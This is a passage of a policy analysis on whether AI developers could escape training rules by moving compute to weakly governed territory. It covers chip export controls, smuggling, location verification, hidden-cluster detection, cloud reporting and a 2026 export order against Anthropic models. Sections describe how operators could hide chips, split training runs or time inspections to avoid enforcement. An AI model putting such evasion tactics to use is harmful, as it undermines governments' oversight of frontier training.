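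Copyright offers another test of whether developers move for lighter rules, because the law that applies often depends on where training takes place. Japan and Singapore both let companies copy protected works for computer analysis on generous terms, partly to encourage AI development. American developers have still done most of their large training runs at home, where they face dozens of copyright lawsuits. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one over pirated books. The test is imperfect, because few developers can have expected a settlement that large when they chose their sites, but the result fits the finding that companies seldom move for lighter rules alone.

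The lack of a clear example is weak evidence about the future. A company that moved to avoid safety rules would have good reason to say it moved for cheap electricity. Until recently, developers also had few binding rules to escape.

### Why a host might decline to regulate

A government that leaves AI training alone may be acting reasonably in its own interest. Tax havens have done well from a similar choice. Dharmapala and Hines cite figures showing that income per person in havens grew by 3.3% a year from 1982 to 1999, compared with 1.4% for the world. A data centre may do less for its host, since it uses a lot of electricity and employs few people once it is built. But it brings investment, and the host may hope for tax revenue, skills and computing power that local companies can use.

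Many governments also see AI mainly as something that foreigners build and sell to them. Schwab and colleagues point out that the places they studied have to govern models made by companies those places cannot license or tax. For many of these governments, getting a fair share of the benefits is the more urgent part of AI policy. Hosting a data centre would at least give them something physical to license, tax or disconnect. They might hesitate to impose strict rules on training if they thought the developer would then choose a neighbouring country.

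Some worry that governments are giving away too much to investors. LatinAmerican Post's *Latin America's Data Center Gold Rush Tests Water, Power, Sovereignty* (2026) asks whether the region will gain digital sovereignty or merely rent out its land, water and power again. Americas Quarterly's *Latin America's Data Center Gold Rush* (2026) urges governments to define "rules of engagement" to get better terms from investors. A government that followed this advice would be stricter about water, jobs and access to computers, but might still not care what foreigners were training.

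Hosts also have reason to distrust rules that others wrote. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries had taken part in none of seven major international AI governance efforts. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, helped negotiate its AI treaty. Schwab and colleagues note that five of them were Latin American, the rest were rich, and none were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. A country that did not help draft a limit on training might suspect that the limit was mainly meant to protect the companies already ahead.

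This distrust does not always lead to weak rules. Schwab and colleagues report that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in their sample, and that Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 countries. Foreign data centres can also endanger their hosts, and Brookings warns that they may attract attacks from their owners' enemies. Iran's strikes in 2026 gave Gulf governments more reason to ask what their tenants' computers are doing.

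## Chips that can be moved, tracked and cut off

AI chips can be moved out of a country when its government changes the rules, unlike the land described by concepts such as limited statehood and ungoverned territory. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kg, so the 100,000 chips in the earlier example would weigh about 1,600 tonnes with their servers, and about 16 large cargo planes could carry them. A map of weak governments therefore doesn't show where the chips will be next year, or whether a developer in any of those places could get them.

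If a host government bans a kind of training, the owners of the machines may move them abroad or hide them. But a haven can't make its own chips. The chips come from a few factories in countries whose governments can stop sales to particular buyers.

### How bitcoin miners responded to China's ban

China's ban on bitcoin mining in June 2021 is the best test of what happens when a strong government outlaws a use of specialised chips. Cambridge University researchers tracked the industry through mining pools, whose members combine their machines and share the rewards. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) used data from four pools with about 37% of the network's computing power. *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022) continued the series after the ban.

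| Share of world bitcoin mining | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | About 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |

China's share of mining was falling well before the ban, so the ban doesn't explain the whole decline. Many Chinese miners were also used to moving, because each year they took their machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan for the rainy season, when hydroelectric power there was cheap. During the 2020 rainy season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1%, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%.

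The network's total computing power hit its low point on June 27, 2021. By late December it had almost recovered to its pre-ban level, largely because miners had moved their machines abroad.

China's reported share of world mining was close to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22.3% in September. The Cambridge researchers doubted that anyone could have built so much capacity in a month, and thought it more likely that many miners had never stopped and had at first disguised their location. The near-zero figures were therefore probably wrong, and the later ones are uncertain too. The same data showed 3% of world mining in Germany, where the researchers knew of no significant mining.

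Hidden mining in China also seems to have grown. The reported figures imply that its computing power rose by about 30% between September and January, although its share fell because mining elsewhere grew faster. Computing can be hidden even in governed territory. China's government has far more power to enforce its decisions than most, but it couldn't eliminate an industry of small, scattered machines.

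### Why AI clusters are harder to move

AI chips can be moved by lorry as easily as bitcoin-mining machines, but a large cluster needs a suitable building at its destination. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, 100 H100s and their cooling can fit in a 12-metre container, while 10,000 need a large water-cooled plant. Engineers would also have to rebuild and test the network that joins the chips before training could resume.

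Leaving the 100,000 chips in the example idle for three months would waste about $190 million, not counting the cost of shipping or building work. A developer that expected expulsion could prepare a second site in advance, but would then have to pay for both.

Moving the model would be much easier, since the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model take up about 800 gigabytes and fit on a single drive. A government that seized the building would have the expensive equipment but might not stop the project.

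### Where the chips come from

Few companies can do each step of making an AI chip. A designer such as Nvidia sends its plans to TSMC, which makes the processor using ASML's machines. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that supplies the processor with data. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a single package, and no other company does this at a comparable scale. Server makers install the finished chips in servers.

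Chinese factories make AI chips too, but a militia or small state that turned to them would depend on China's permission instead.

The United States claims authority over many chips made abroad because their makers use American technology. A factory must presume that an advanced chip is subject to export controls unless it has grounds not to. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer is in a country subject to licence requirements, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A front company would therefore find it harder to avoid the controls by ordering chips of its own design.

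### Export licences and the map of states

American export licences depend heavily on the destination. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally scrapped it in November 2026 with a new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need licences for countries on several lists, including those under American arms embargoes. The new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers will divert chips. Companies with American headquarters are exempt in these five countries if the exporter files reports.

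The lists name recognised states, so they cover breakaway territories without mentioning them. Georgia, Moldova and Somalia have long been listed, so chips for Abkhazia, Transnistria or Somaliland need a licence regardless of who controls those territories. Myanmar and Libya are also listed. Angola and Mozambique, where oil and gas companies run guarded enclaves, have not been listed.

Singapore is one of the best-governed countries in the world, but it is on the new list because of its trade. American officials chose the five additions mainly to keep chips away from China, so the list does not reliably show where a developer could escape rules on training.

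Licensing policy can also loosen. In January 2026 the US government began reviewing licence applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of refusing them by default. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the conditions include tests by an American third party and safeguards against misuse by remote customers.

### Smuggling cases

In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China illegally. The prosecutors said 400 A100s had reached China, and that officers had stopped two more shipments containing ten H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 400 A100s could perform about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days, far below any current legal threshold.

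In a later and much larger case, the Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with illegally sending $2.5 billion worth of servers and other AI technology to China, according to a June 2026 report by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, relaying the American broadcaster NBC. At the price used in the training example, $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 H100s, although it would buy fewer newer chips. If the charge is true, smugglers moved enough equipment for a site almost as large as the one in the example.

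A developer in militia territory would have to compete with Chinese buyers for smuggled chips. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had reached $2.8 million by November 2026. A rich developer could pay that, but it would also need a steady supply of spare parts, and each order would give investigators another chance to find the middlemen.

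### Renting chips in another country

A company that cannot buy chips can rent them instead. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, gained access to more than 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Norway through a Singaporean subsidiary (Morales 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). The subsidiary accounted for 73% of 2025 revenue at Nscale, the British company that owned the chips. ByteDance did not have to move any chips, and it used them in a country with a competent government.

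American lawmakers called this kind of arrangement a loophole. The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). Nvidia later told its overseas partners to keep at least 51% of rentals for non-Chinese customers, according to Downing's report.

The November rule is much stricter than the bill. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H100s. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with.

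ByteDance's chips in Norway would exceed the limit about six times over, though the rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos. Training on 760 H100s for 90 days would use about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold.

The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after receiving its chips. Centres that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence rules. A permissive state could therefore lose access to chips because of what its tenants do.

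These controls depend on where the customer is based, not on whether its training is safe. The remote-access rule would not stop an American or European developer from renting chips in a country without AI rules.

### Checking where a chip is

Governments and suppliers also want to know where chips go after the sale. One method is to time a chip's reply to a message from a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a thousandth of a second, so a chip whose reply arrives within that time must be within about 100 km of the server. A slower reply proves less, because the network may have delayed it.

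On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The company said it wanted to combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or what will happen to companies that refuse.

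The software relies on signed reports that only Nvidia's two newest generations of chips can produce, which excludes H100s. Voltgrid News also cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that timing a chip's replies can locate it to within about 20 miles at best. Neither method shows what a customer is doing with the chip.

An error of 20 miles would matter most at borders, where RAND found almost all the ungoverned territories it studied. Myawaddy is across a river from the Thai town of Mae Sot. Most of Transnistria is within 20 miles of land that Moldova's government controls, and Sealand is seven miles from England. A timing check could show that a chip had left Singapore for the Thai border, but probably not which side it was on.

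The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some way of checking whether exported chips have gone to forbidden destinations. The options include inspections, company reports and timing signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, said Nvidia had told him privately that it could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

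In November 2026, Congress was considering adding the Chip Security Act to its annual defence legislation. The version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill requires only "periodic" inspections, so owners who knew the date could move their chips before the inspectors came.

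Some proposals go further and would let a regulator disable chips, for example by making them need a new digital licence every few months to keep working. A haven's chips could then be stopped without anyone having to reach the building. No current law requires such licences, and millions of chips already in use lack the necessary security features. Foreign governments might also refuse to buy chips that Washington could switch off. For now, suppliers can cut off spare parts, repairs and software updates, but a site might keep running for years without them.

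### Three tasks for enforcement

Enforcing an agreement between governments to limit the training of advanced AI would involve three tasks, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, a July 2026 paper by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a research and campaign group. Inspectors would have to stop people from using monitored chips to break the rules, governments would have to ensure that new chips go only to monitored sites, and somebody would have to find the chips that are already elsewhere.

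Koopmanschap and Barten then examined how each task changes as developers need fewer chips to train a dangerous model. Monitoring known chips costs more when more people could break the rules, but it remains possible because inspectors can watch each chip and shut down a site if they have doubts. Controlling new chips also remains possible because so few factories make them, and in the worst case governments could halt production. Secret factories cannot make frontier chips today, and even a simpler factory would be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

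Finding hidden chips is the task that fails first. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by Epoch AI that show how incomplete public knowledge is:

| Frontier AI chips | Number | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 20.2 million | 100% |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million | 78% |
| In facilities that Epoch AI has identified | About 3 million | 15% |

Most of the chips outside identified facilities are not being deliberately hidden. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and a company's ownership of chips is often public even when the location of each chip is not. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips to an owner, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million chips would still be enough for ten sites like the example, though many of them probably belong to ordinary small companies.

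They conclude that outsiders can still find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide them. Smaller sites quickly become harder to tell from ordinary buildings, and there are far more buildings to check. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide using more than 10 MW, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 using more than 0.1 MW. They cannot rule out that an owner could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

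The figure of 10,000 comes from one study, which used a program to look for data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training above a specific number of operations. At the speeds assumed in the example, exceeding the highest of these limits in 90 days would take about a thousand times as many chips as exceeding the lowest.

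| Ban on training above | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | Chance that outsiders would find the site |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP (two proposals) | 320,000 | High |
| 10^25 FLOP (one proposal) | 3,200 | Uncertain, even without concealment |
| 10^24 FLOP (Scher and colleagues) | 320 | Low |

A ban on frontier training is therefore much easier to enforce than a ban on training models that match the frontier of a few years earlier. If governments stopped new chips from leaking, hidden ones would eventually wear out, but perhaps not fast enough. If training methods kept improving at the rate Epoch AI estimated, a hidden site could lose most of its chips over four years and still become able to train a model as good as the one in the example.

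Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility. They assume that governments will monitor or dismantle a hidden site once somebody finds it, and they leave aside legal obstacles and sovereignty disputes. That assumption would be doubtful for a large site on a militia's land. A small site might go unnoticed in a country with a capable government, as many Chinese bitcoin miners did, so its owner would have little reason to deal with a militia.

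### Training at several sites

Developers no longer have to keep all the chips for a training run in one building. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023. Shilov (2026) reported in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that clusters of more than 100,000 chips are spreading beyond single data centres because of power and cooling limits, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect data centres across regions.

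In the simplest arrangement, each site has a copy of the model and trains it on different data. The sites regularly combine what their copies have learned, so that all continue from the same weights. Doing this after every step requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges, but training is then somewhat less efficient or the model somewhat worse.

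In 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect used such a method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on computers spread across three continents. The run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, one five-thousandth of the amount in the example. The run is good evidence that the method works for small models but weak evidence that it works for the largest ones.

Spreading a training run across several sites weakens any rule that depends on finding one very large building. Together, the sites could have enough chips to train a frontier model even if none of them stood out. The EU's threshold would still apply to the whole run, but an inspector at one site could see only part of it.

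The new American rule on remote access tries to deal with this by adding up the computing power of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites connected to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. But the rule counts only the computing that these sites provide to companies from the listed countries.

A developer in weakly governed territory could split a training run across several smaller sites, each using a local power supply too small for the whole run. But the developer would need agreements with several commanders, and losing one site could slow the others. The sites would also need better connections than a single remote site. Renting space in several well-governed countries would be simpler, and each government might see only an ordinary data centre with a foreign customer. A regulator would need the developer's own records to calculate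 the run's total size.

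## How rules reach companies wherever their machines are

A regulator that cannot inspect a data centre may still be able to get the records it needs from the company that owns the machines. An AI company has shareholders, engineers, lenders, suppliers and customers, usually in several countries, and each country's government can put pressure on it. An insurgent group, by contrast, loses much of its power if it loses the land it holds.

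When ByteDance used Nvidia chips in Norway, five governments had some claim to regulate what it did. Norway had authority over the building, Britain over the company that owned the chips, Singapore over the subsidiary that rented them, China over the parent company, and the United States over the technology. A developer that used chips in militia territory would escape only the authority over the building. Similarly, HavenCo's customers could put their data on Sealand, but a court could still jail their managers.

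### Legal grounds for regulating conduct abroad

Under international law, a government may regulate what its companies do abroad, but it may not send police or inspectors into another country without that country's consent. It therefore has to enforce its rules against something within its reach, such as a bank account, a subsidiary, a shipment or a visiting manager. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, point out that several governments can claim authority over the same data centre. Whether a government actually controls the centre depends on its power to enforce its claim, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments.

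Governments usually regulate what happens on their own territory, but they can also regulate their citizens and companies wherever they act. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 requires cloud companies under American jurisdiction to produce data they control, even if they store it abroad. With the right court order, an American prosecutor could obtain records of a training run from an American company's data centre in Malaysia. Chinese laws also require the country's companies to hand over data they hold abroad.

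Governments sometimes regulate foreigners whose conduct abroad has substantial effects at home. American courts have applied competition law to foreign cartels on this basis since 1945. The EU's AI Act also covers some companies outside the EU if people inside it use the output of their AI systems. An Indian firm that used an AI system in Bangalore to rank job applicants for a French employer could have duties under the Act. A developer in a militia's territory whose model helped criminals attack German hospitals might face charges in Germany, but prosecutors would first have to catch someone to charge.

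A government has more practical leverage over companies that want to sell in its market, because they could lose access to it. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, whether or not it has an office there and wherever it trained the model. A provider outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative inside it, who must keep technical documents ready for officials. Legislators also wrote in the Act's preamble that providers must respect EU copyright rules wherever they copied the training data. A company that trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in Transnistria and sold it in Germany would therefore have the same duties as if it had trained the model in Paris.

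The developer can avoid those duties by staying out of the market. In 2024 Meta withheld new models that handled images as well as text from the EU, complaining that regulation there was unpredictable.

The United States also claims authority over technology after it leaves the country. Cremean (2026) attributes this reach to catch-all controls, which can cover unlisted goods because of their use or buyer, and to the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign goods made with American technology. According to Morrison Foerster, American chips stay under control even inside a foreign-made machine under the November 2026 rule on remote access. Chip export licensing depends on this kind of claim. Other governments often object to it because it lets Washington regulate a sale between two foreign companies in a third country.

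### Who runs data centres outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues estimated how much of the world's computing the United States could regulate through the companies that operate it. They compiled a list of 775 data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. To find them, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, in 2024 about "sovereign compute projects" in each of 193 countries, and searched by hand where it gave no clear result. They took their data from news articles, government announcements and industry reports rather than the tool's summaries.

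Richardson and colleagues looked for each project's operator, meaning a company that ran the site or provided cloud services from it. Because chip counts were public for few projects, they used investment value as a rough measure of computing power. The investments totaled $360 billion, including some projects that were still only planned.

| Nationality of operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
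|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including sites in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Host country, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects but almost half by value. They owned, funded, supplied or otherwise took part in projects worth 93% of the AI investment. Every AI project that gave details of its chips used American designs.

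The list's biggest weakness is that some projects have no known operator. American companies are known to run 48% of the projects by value, or about 75% of those with a known operator. Their share would be 84% if they also ran all the projects without a known operator. The list also has little information on China, which publishes few details of its computing projects. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf states announced their largest AI sites.

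The search may have favoured American companies. The Perplexity query mentioned partnerships with large companies, which probably turned up more projects with well-known partners than an ordinary survey would. Some of the likely operators on the list may also know little about the computing at their sites. One of them, Equinix, mainly rents out space and power for customers' own machines.

Richardson and colleagues combined their result with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity was in the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% gives American authorities a possible claim over 76% of the total, or 80% using the 56% share for AI. The 54% figure comes from a count of cloud companies' very large data centres, but AI chips are more concentrated. Epoch AI's May 2025 count put about 75% of AI computing in the United States and only 10% outside both the United States and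 China. If American companies ran 56% of that 10%, the total would be about 81%, so the 80% estimate for AI still looks roughly right.

Even so, a haven would need only a tiny share of the world's AI chips, so the remaining fifth would leave plenty of room for one. Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of projects without an identifiable American or Chinese operator in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa. A developer avoiding American authority could look for a host there, but would still have to deal with a working local government.

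### Cloud companies as regulators

In 2024 Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies help governments regulate AI developers, much as banks help them detect money laundering. A provider would check a customer's identity before renting out large numbers of chips, keep records, report training runs above a threshold, and cut off customers who broke the rules. Richardson and colleagues see this as a way to regulate chips already abroad, which export licences can no longer stop.

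A provider already has much of the information it would need, because it charges for chips by the hour. At the speed assumed in the training example, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, and 10^26 takes about 70 million. An order that large would stand out in the accounts without anyone reading the customer's code or data. The provider could not always tell whether the customer was training a model or running a finished one, although training usually keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate for weeks, while demand for a finished model rises and falls.

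The US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without finalizing it. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required operators of large computing clusters to assess whether customers planned to train a model covered by the bill, and to be able to shut down that training.

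The November 2026 export rule helps governments reach one group of customers wherever their machines are. It requires data centres to know where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid the rule just by renting through a Singaporean subsidiary.

Even if providers had to report every large training run, customers could split a run among several providers or hide behind a shell company. The largest developers often own their data centres, so Google, for example, would have to report on itself. A developer with its own site in militia territory would have no provider to report it. Reporting by cloud companies would therefore work best against the easiest form of evasion, renting chips in an ordinary data centre abroad.

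### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny foreign nationals access to two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were in the United States or abroad. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it withdrew both models worldwide within hours.

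The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop a model from doing something dangerous. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find too.

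Rozenshtein calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction, with immediate effect and no public consultation. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners of every nationality. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

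It was unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. Anthropic's weights stay on its servers, while users send questions and get answers. Tech Policy Press describes this as cross-border access to a capability, not possession of the technology. Harvard Law Review notes that the department had classed cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and had stated in 2016 that potential access to technology was not the same as releasing it. The department could argue that foreigners might copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. But its rules exempt the similar case of someone who receives a working program and might, with much effort, reconstruct the source code.

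Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible, while the Harvard Law Review calls it novel and uncertain. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on procedures for these and future models. He kept the option to reimpose the controls. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the controls were hard to sustain while users could get comparable capabilities elsewhere.

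Anthropic obeyed an order it disagreed with, and no official had to find or enter a data centre. It would probably have obeyed just as quickly if the servers had been in Norway. An American developer with a site in militia territory would have just as much reason to obey if its managers and customers were still in the United States. But the order to Anthropic restricted the use of two finished models and did not stop the company from training others, so it is weaker evidence that an order could stop a training run.

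The order could also have disrupted research. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights alone would barely affect ordinary users, but would shut out employees who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. AI companies rely heavily on such employees, so a government can put pressure on a developer through its staff as well as its sales.

### Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad

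On November 20, 2026, President Trump first said he would not allow American companies to build data centres in other countries, then said they could but would pay "a tremendous tax", as Mollman (2026) reports in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*. He also said his administration would stop a planned data centre in Finland. His stated reasons were jobs and competition with China, not AI safety.

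Trump gave no details of how he would enforce the policy and said he had not yet told his officials, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *US tech companies that build AI data centres in other countries* (2026). No formal proposal had appeared publicly by early December. A new federal tax would normally need an act of Congress.

It was also unclear which sites the tax would cover, because many cloud data centres run AI alongside ordinary work. Deutscher (2026), in *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad*, notes that Google had recently committed €13 billion to Finland and that Amazon Web Services planned to invest €18 billion in Germany. Outlook India (2026), in *Trump AI Data Centre Tax Threat*, asked whether the tax could affect $160 billion of planned investment in Indian data centres.

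Trump threatened the tax one day after the new export rule took effect. The rule exempts American companies from some licence requirements abroad, and the tax would penalise some of those companies for using the exemption.

If American companies ran data centres only in the United States, the US government could inspect their machines more easily. But foreign companies would then run more of the data centres abroad, and the government would lose some of the authority that Richardson and colleagues measured. They recommend looking for ways to encourage American companies to keep running sites in strategic locations.

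### Moving the headquarters

A developer could try to escape its home state's rules by moving to another country. Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, left China soon after it was founded in 2017, moved to Japan, announced a move to Malta, and later claimed to have no headquarters. It still had American customers, and in November 2023 it pleaded guilty to breaking American laws on money laundering and sanctions and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, flew to Seattle to plead guilty although he lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States.

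The home state may also claim that its rules still cover a company's technology after the company moves abroad. Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, moved to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry announced a review of whether the deal complied with Chinese rules, including those on exporting technology.

Legislators can refuse to recognise a company's move abroad if it happens mainly on paper. Since 2004, American tax law has treated some companies that reincorporate abroad as American if their former shareholders still own at least 80% of the new company. A similar rule could treat an AI developer as domestic if it reincorporated abroad with mostly the same owners.

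A Chinese developer that actually moved its parent company, managers and offices to Singapore might avoid the November export rule. But it would still need chips, staff and customers, and Singapore's government would gain authority over it. Moving the headquarters therefore does little to make militia territory more useful. A developer would more likely choose a permissive state with courts and banks, and could put its data centre there too.

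### States that refuse to cooperate

A company's government may tell it to ignore foreign rules, but the company can do so safely only if it can manage without what foreigners supply. After the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, the EU forbade European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. The French oil company Total left a large Iranian gas project anyway. American banks took part in more than 90% of Total's financing, and American investors held over 30% of its shares.

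Huawei, the Chinese technology company, had a much larger home market and strong support from its government. The United States cut it off from many suppliers in 2019 and 2020, and its revenue fell by almost 30% in 2021 but had nearly returned to the 2020 level by 2024. Huawei also makes AI chips, so a Chinese developer may be able to replace some of the equipment that the United States controls.

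Territory matters a great deal when a developer is protected by a state that can replace the market, banking and chips it loses. Other governments can still put pressure on the developer's foreign business, but only the state that controls the site can send in inspectors or order the power company to disconnect it. A foreign regulator would have to bargain with that state. A militia cannot offer the same protection, because it has no home market, banking system or chip industry.

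### Developers that need no foreign customers

A company that does no business in a country can often ignore fines from that country's regulators. Clearview AI, an American company that sells face-recognition software to police, collected photographs of Europeans from the internet. Between 2022 and 2024, regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it more than €90 million in total. Clearview responded to the Dutch fine by saying that it had no offices or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable.

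Threatening to exclude an AI developer from the European market would also achieve little if the developer trained a model for its own use or for a government at home. DeepSeek, for example, did not need foreign customers to get started, because it grew out of a Chinese hedge fund whose profits paid for its early work.

Governments could still put pressure on a developer without foreign customers through its other foreign ties, since it may have lenders, imported chips or engineers whose families live abroad. Clearview ignored European regulators from the United States, but it still had to obey American courts. A developer's location can put it beyond governments' reach only if it can also do without such ties, or already has everything it needs for the training run. A state-funded project with a stock of chips at home comes closest to meeting this condition. A private company in militia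 territory could meet it for a while, but would need new parts from abroad whenever its spares ran out.

### Publishing the weights after training

Most rules on companies become much less effective once a developer publishes a model's weights. Even if the developer later pays a fine, goes out of business or obeys an order to delete its copy, people who downloaded the weights can keep using them. A 400-billion-parameter model would fit in the memory of two servers with eight H100s each, so a group that could never have trained the model could still afford to run it.

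The EU's rules still apply to the developer. The AI Act relaxes some duties for free and open-source models, but not for those that pose systemic risk. American export rules are weaker here. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule formally removed the Biden administration's control on model weights. Harvard Law Review also notes an exception for software that is already widely available.

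Italy's dispute with DeepSeek in January 2025 shows that a national ban does little to stop people from using a model whose weights have been published. The Italian data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data after the company claimed that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. Apple and Google stopped offering the app in Italy. But DeepSeek had already published the weights, so Italians could still download the model or use it through another company.

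Governments can regulate people who download a model and order websites and cloud companies in their territory to stop offering it. This would probably deter most businesses from using it, but it would not recover copies already downloaded or stop a criminal group from running the model on two servers in a rented building.

Publishing a model's weights therefore makes the place of training matter more than moving the headquarters does. A developer that wants to sell access to its model has to stay on reasonable terms with governments for years. A developer that intends to give the weights away needs a site only for long enough to build it and finish one training run, which took 90 days in the example. Even an unreliable militia commander might protect a site for that long. The developer would have to pay for the run without expecting much revenue, so the most likely candidates are a state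 that wants to weaken its rivals, a rich person with strong beliefs about open AI, or a group using much cheaper methods than today's frontier developers.

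## What other governments can do about a site abroad

Suppose several governments have found a large training site in another country and consider it dangerous. The developer has nothing in their territory that a court could seize, and the host state has not acted. The governments could still help the host enforce rules, deny it chips and trade, impose sanctions, sabotage the site or attack it. Whether these responses are lawful depends partly on the host state's legal obligations to other countries.

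### The duty of the host state

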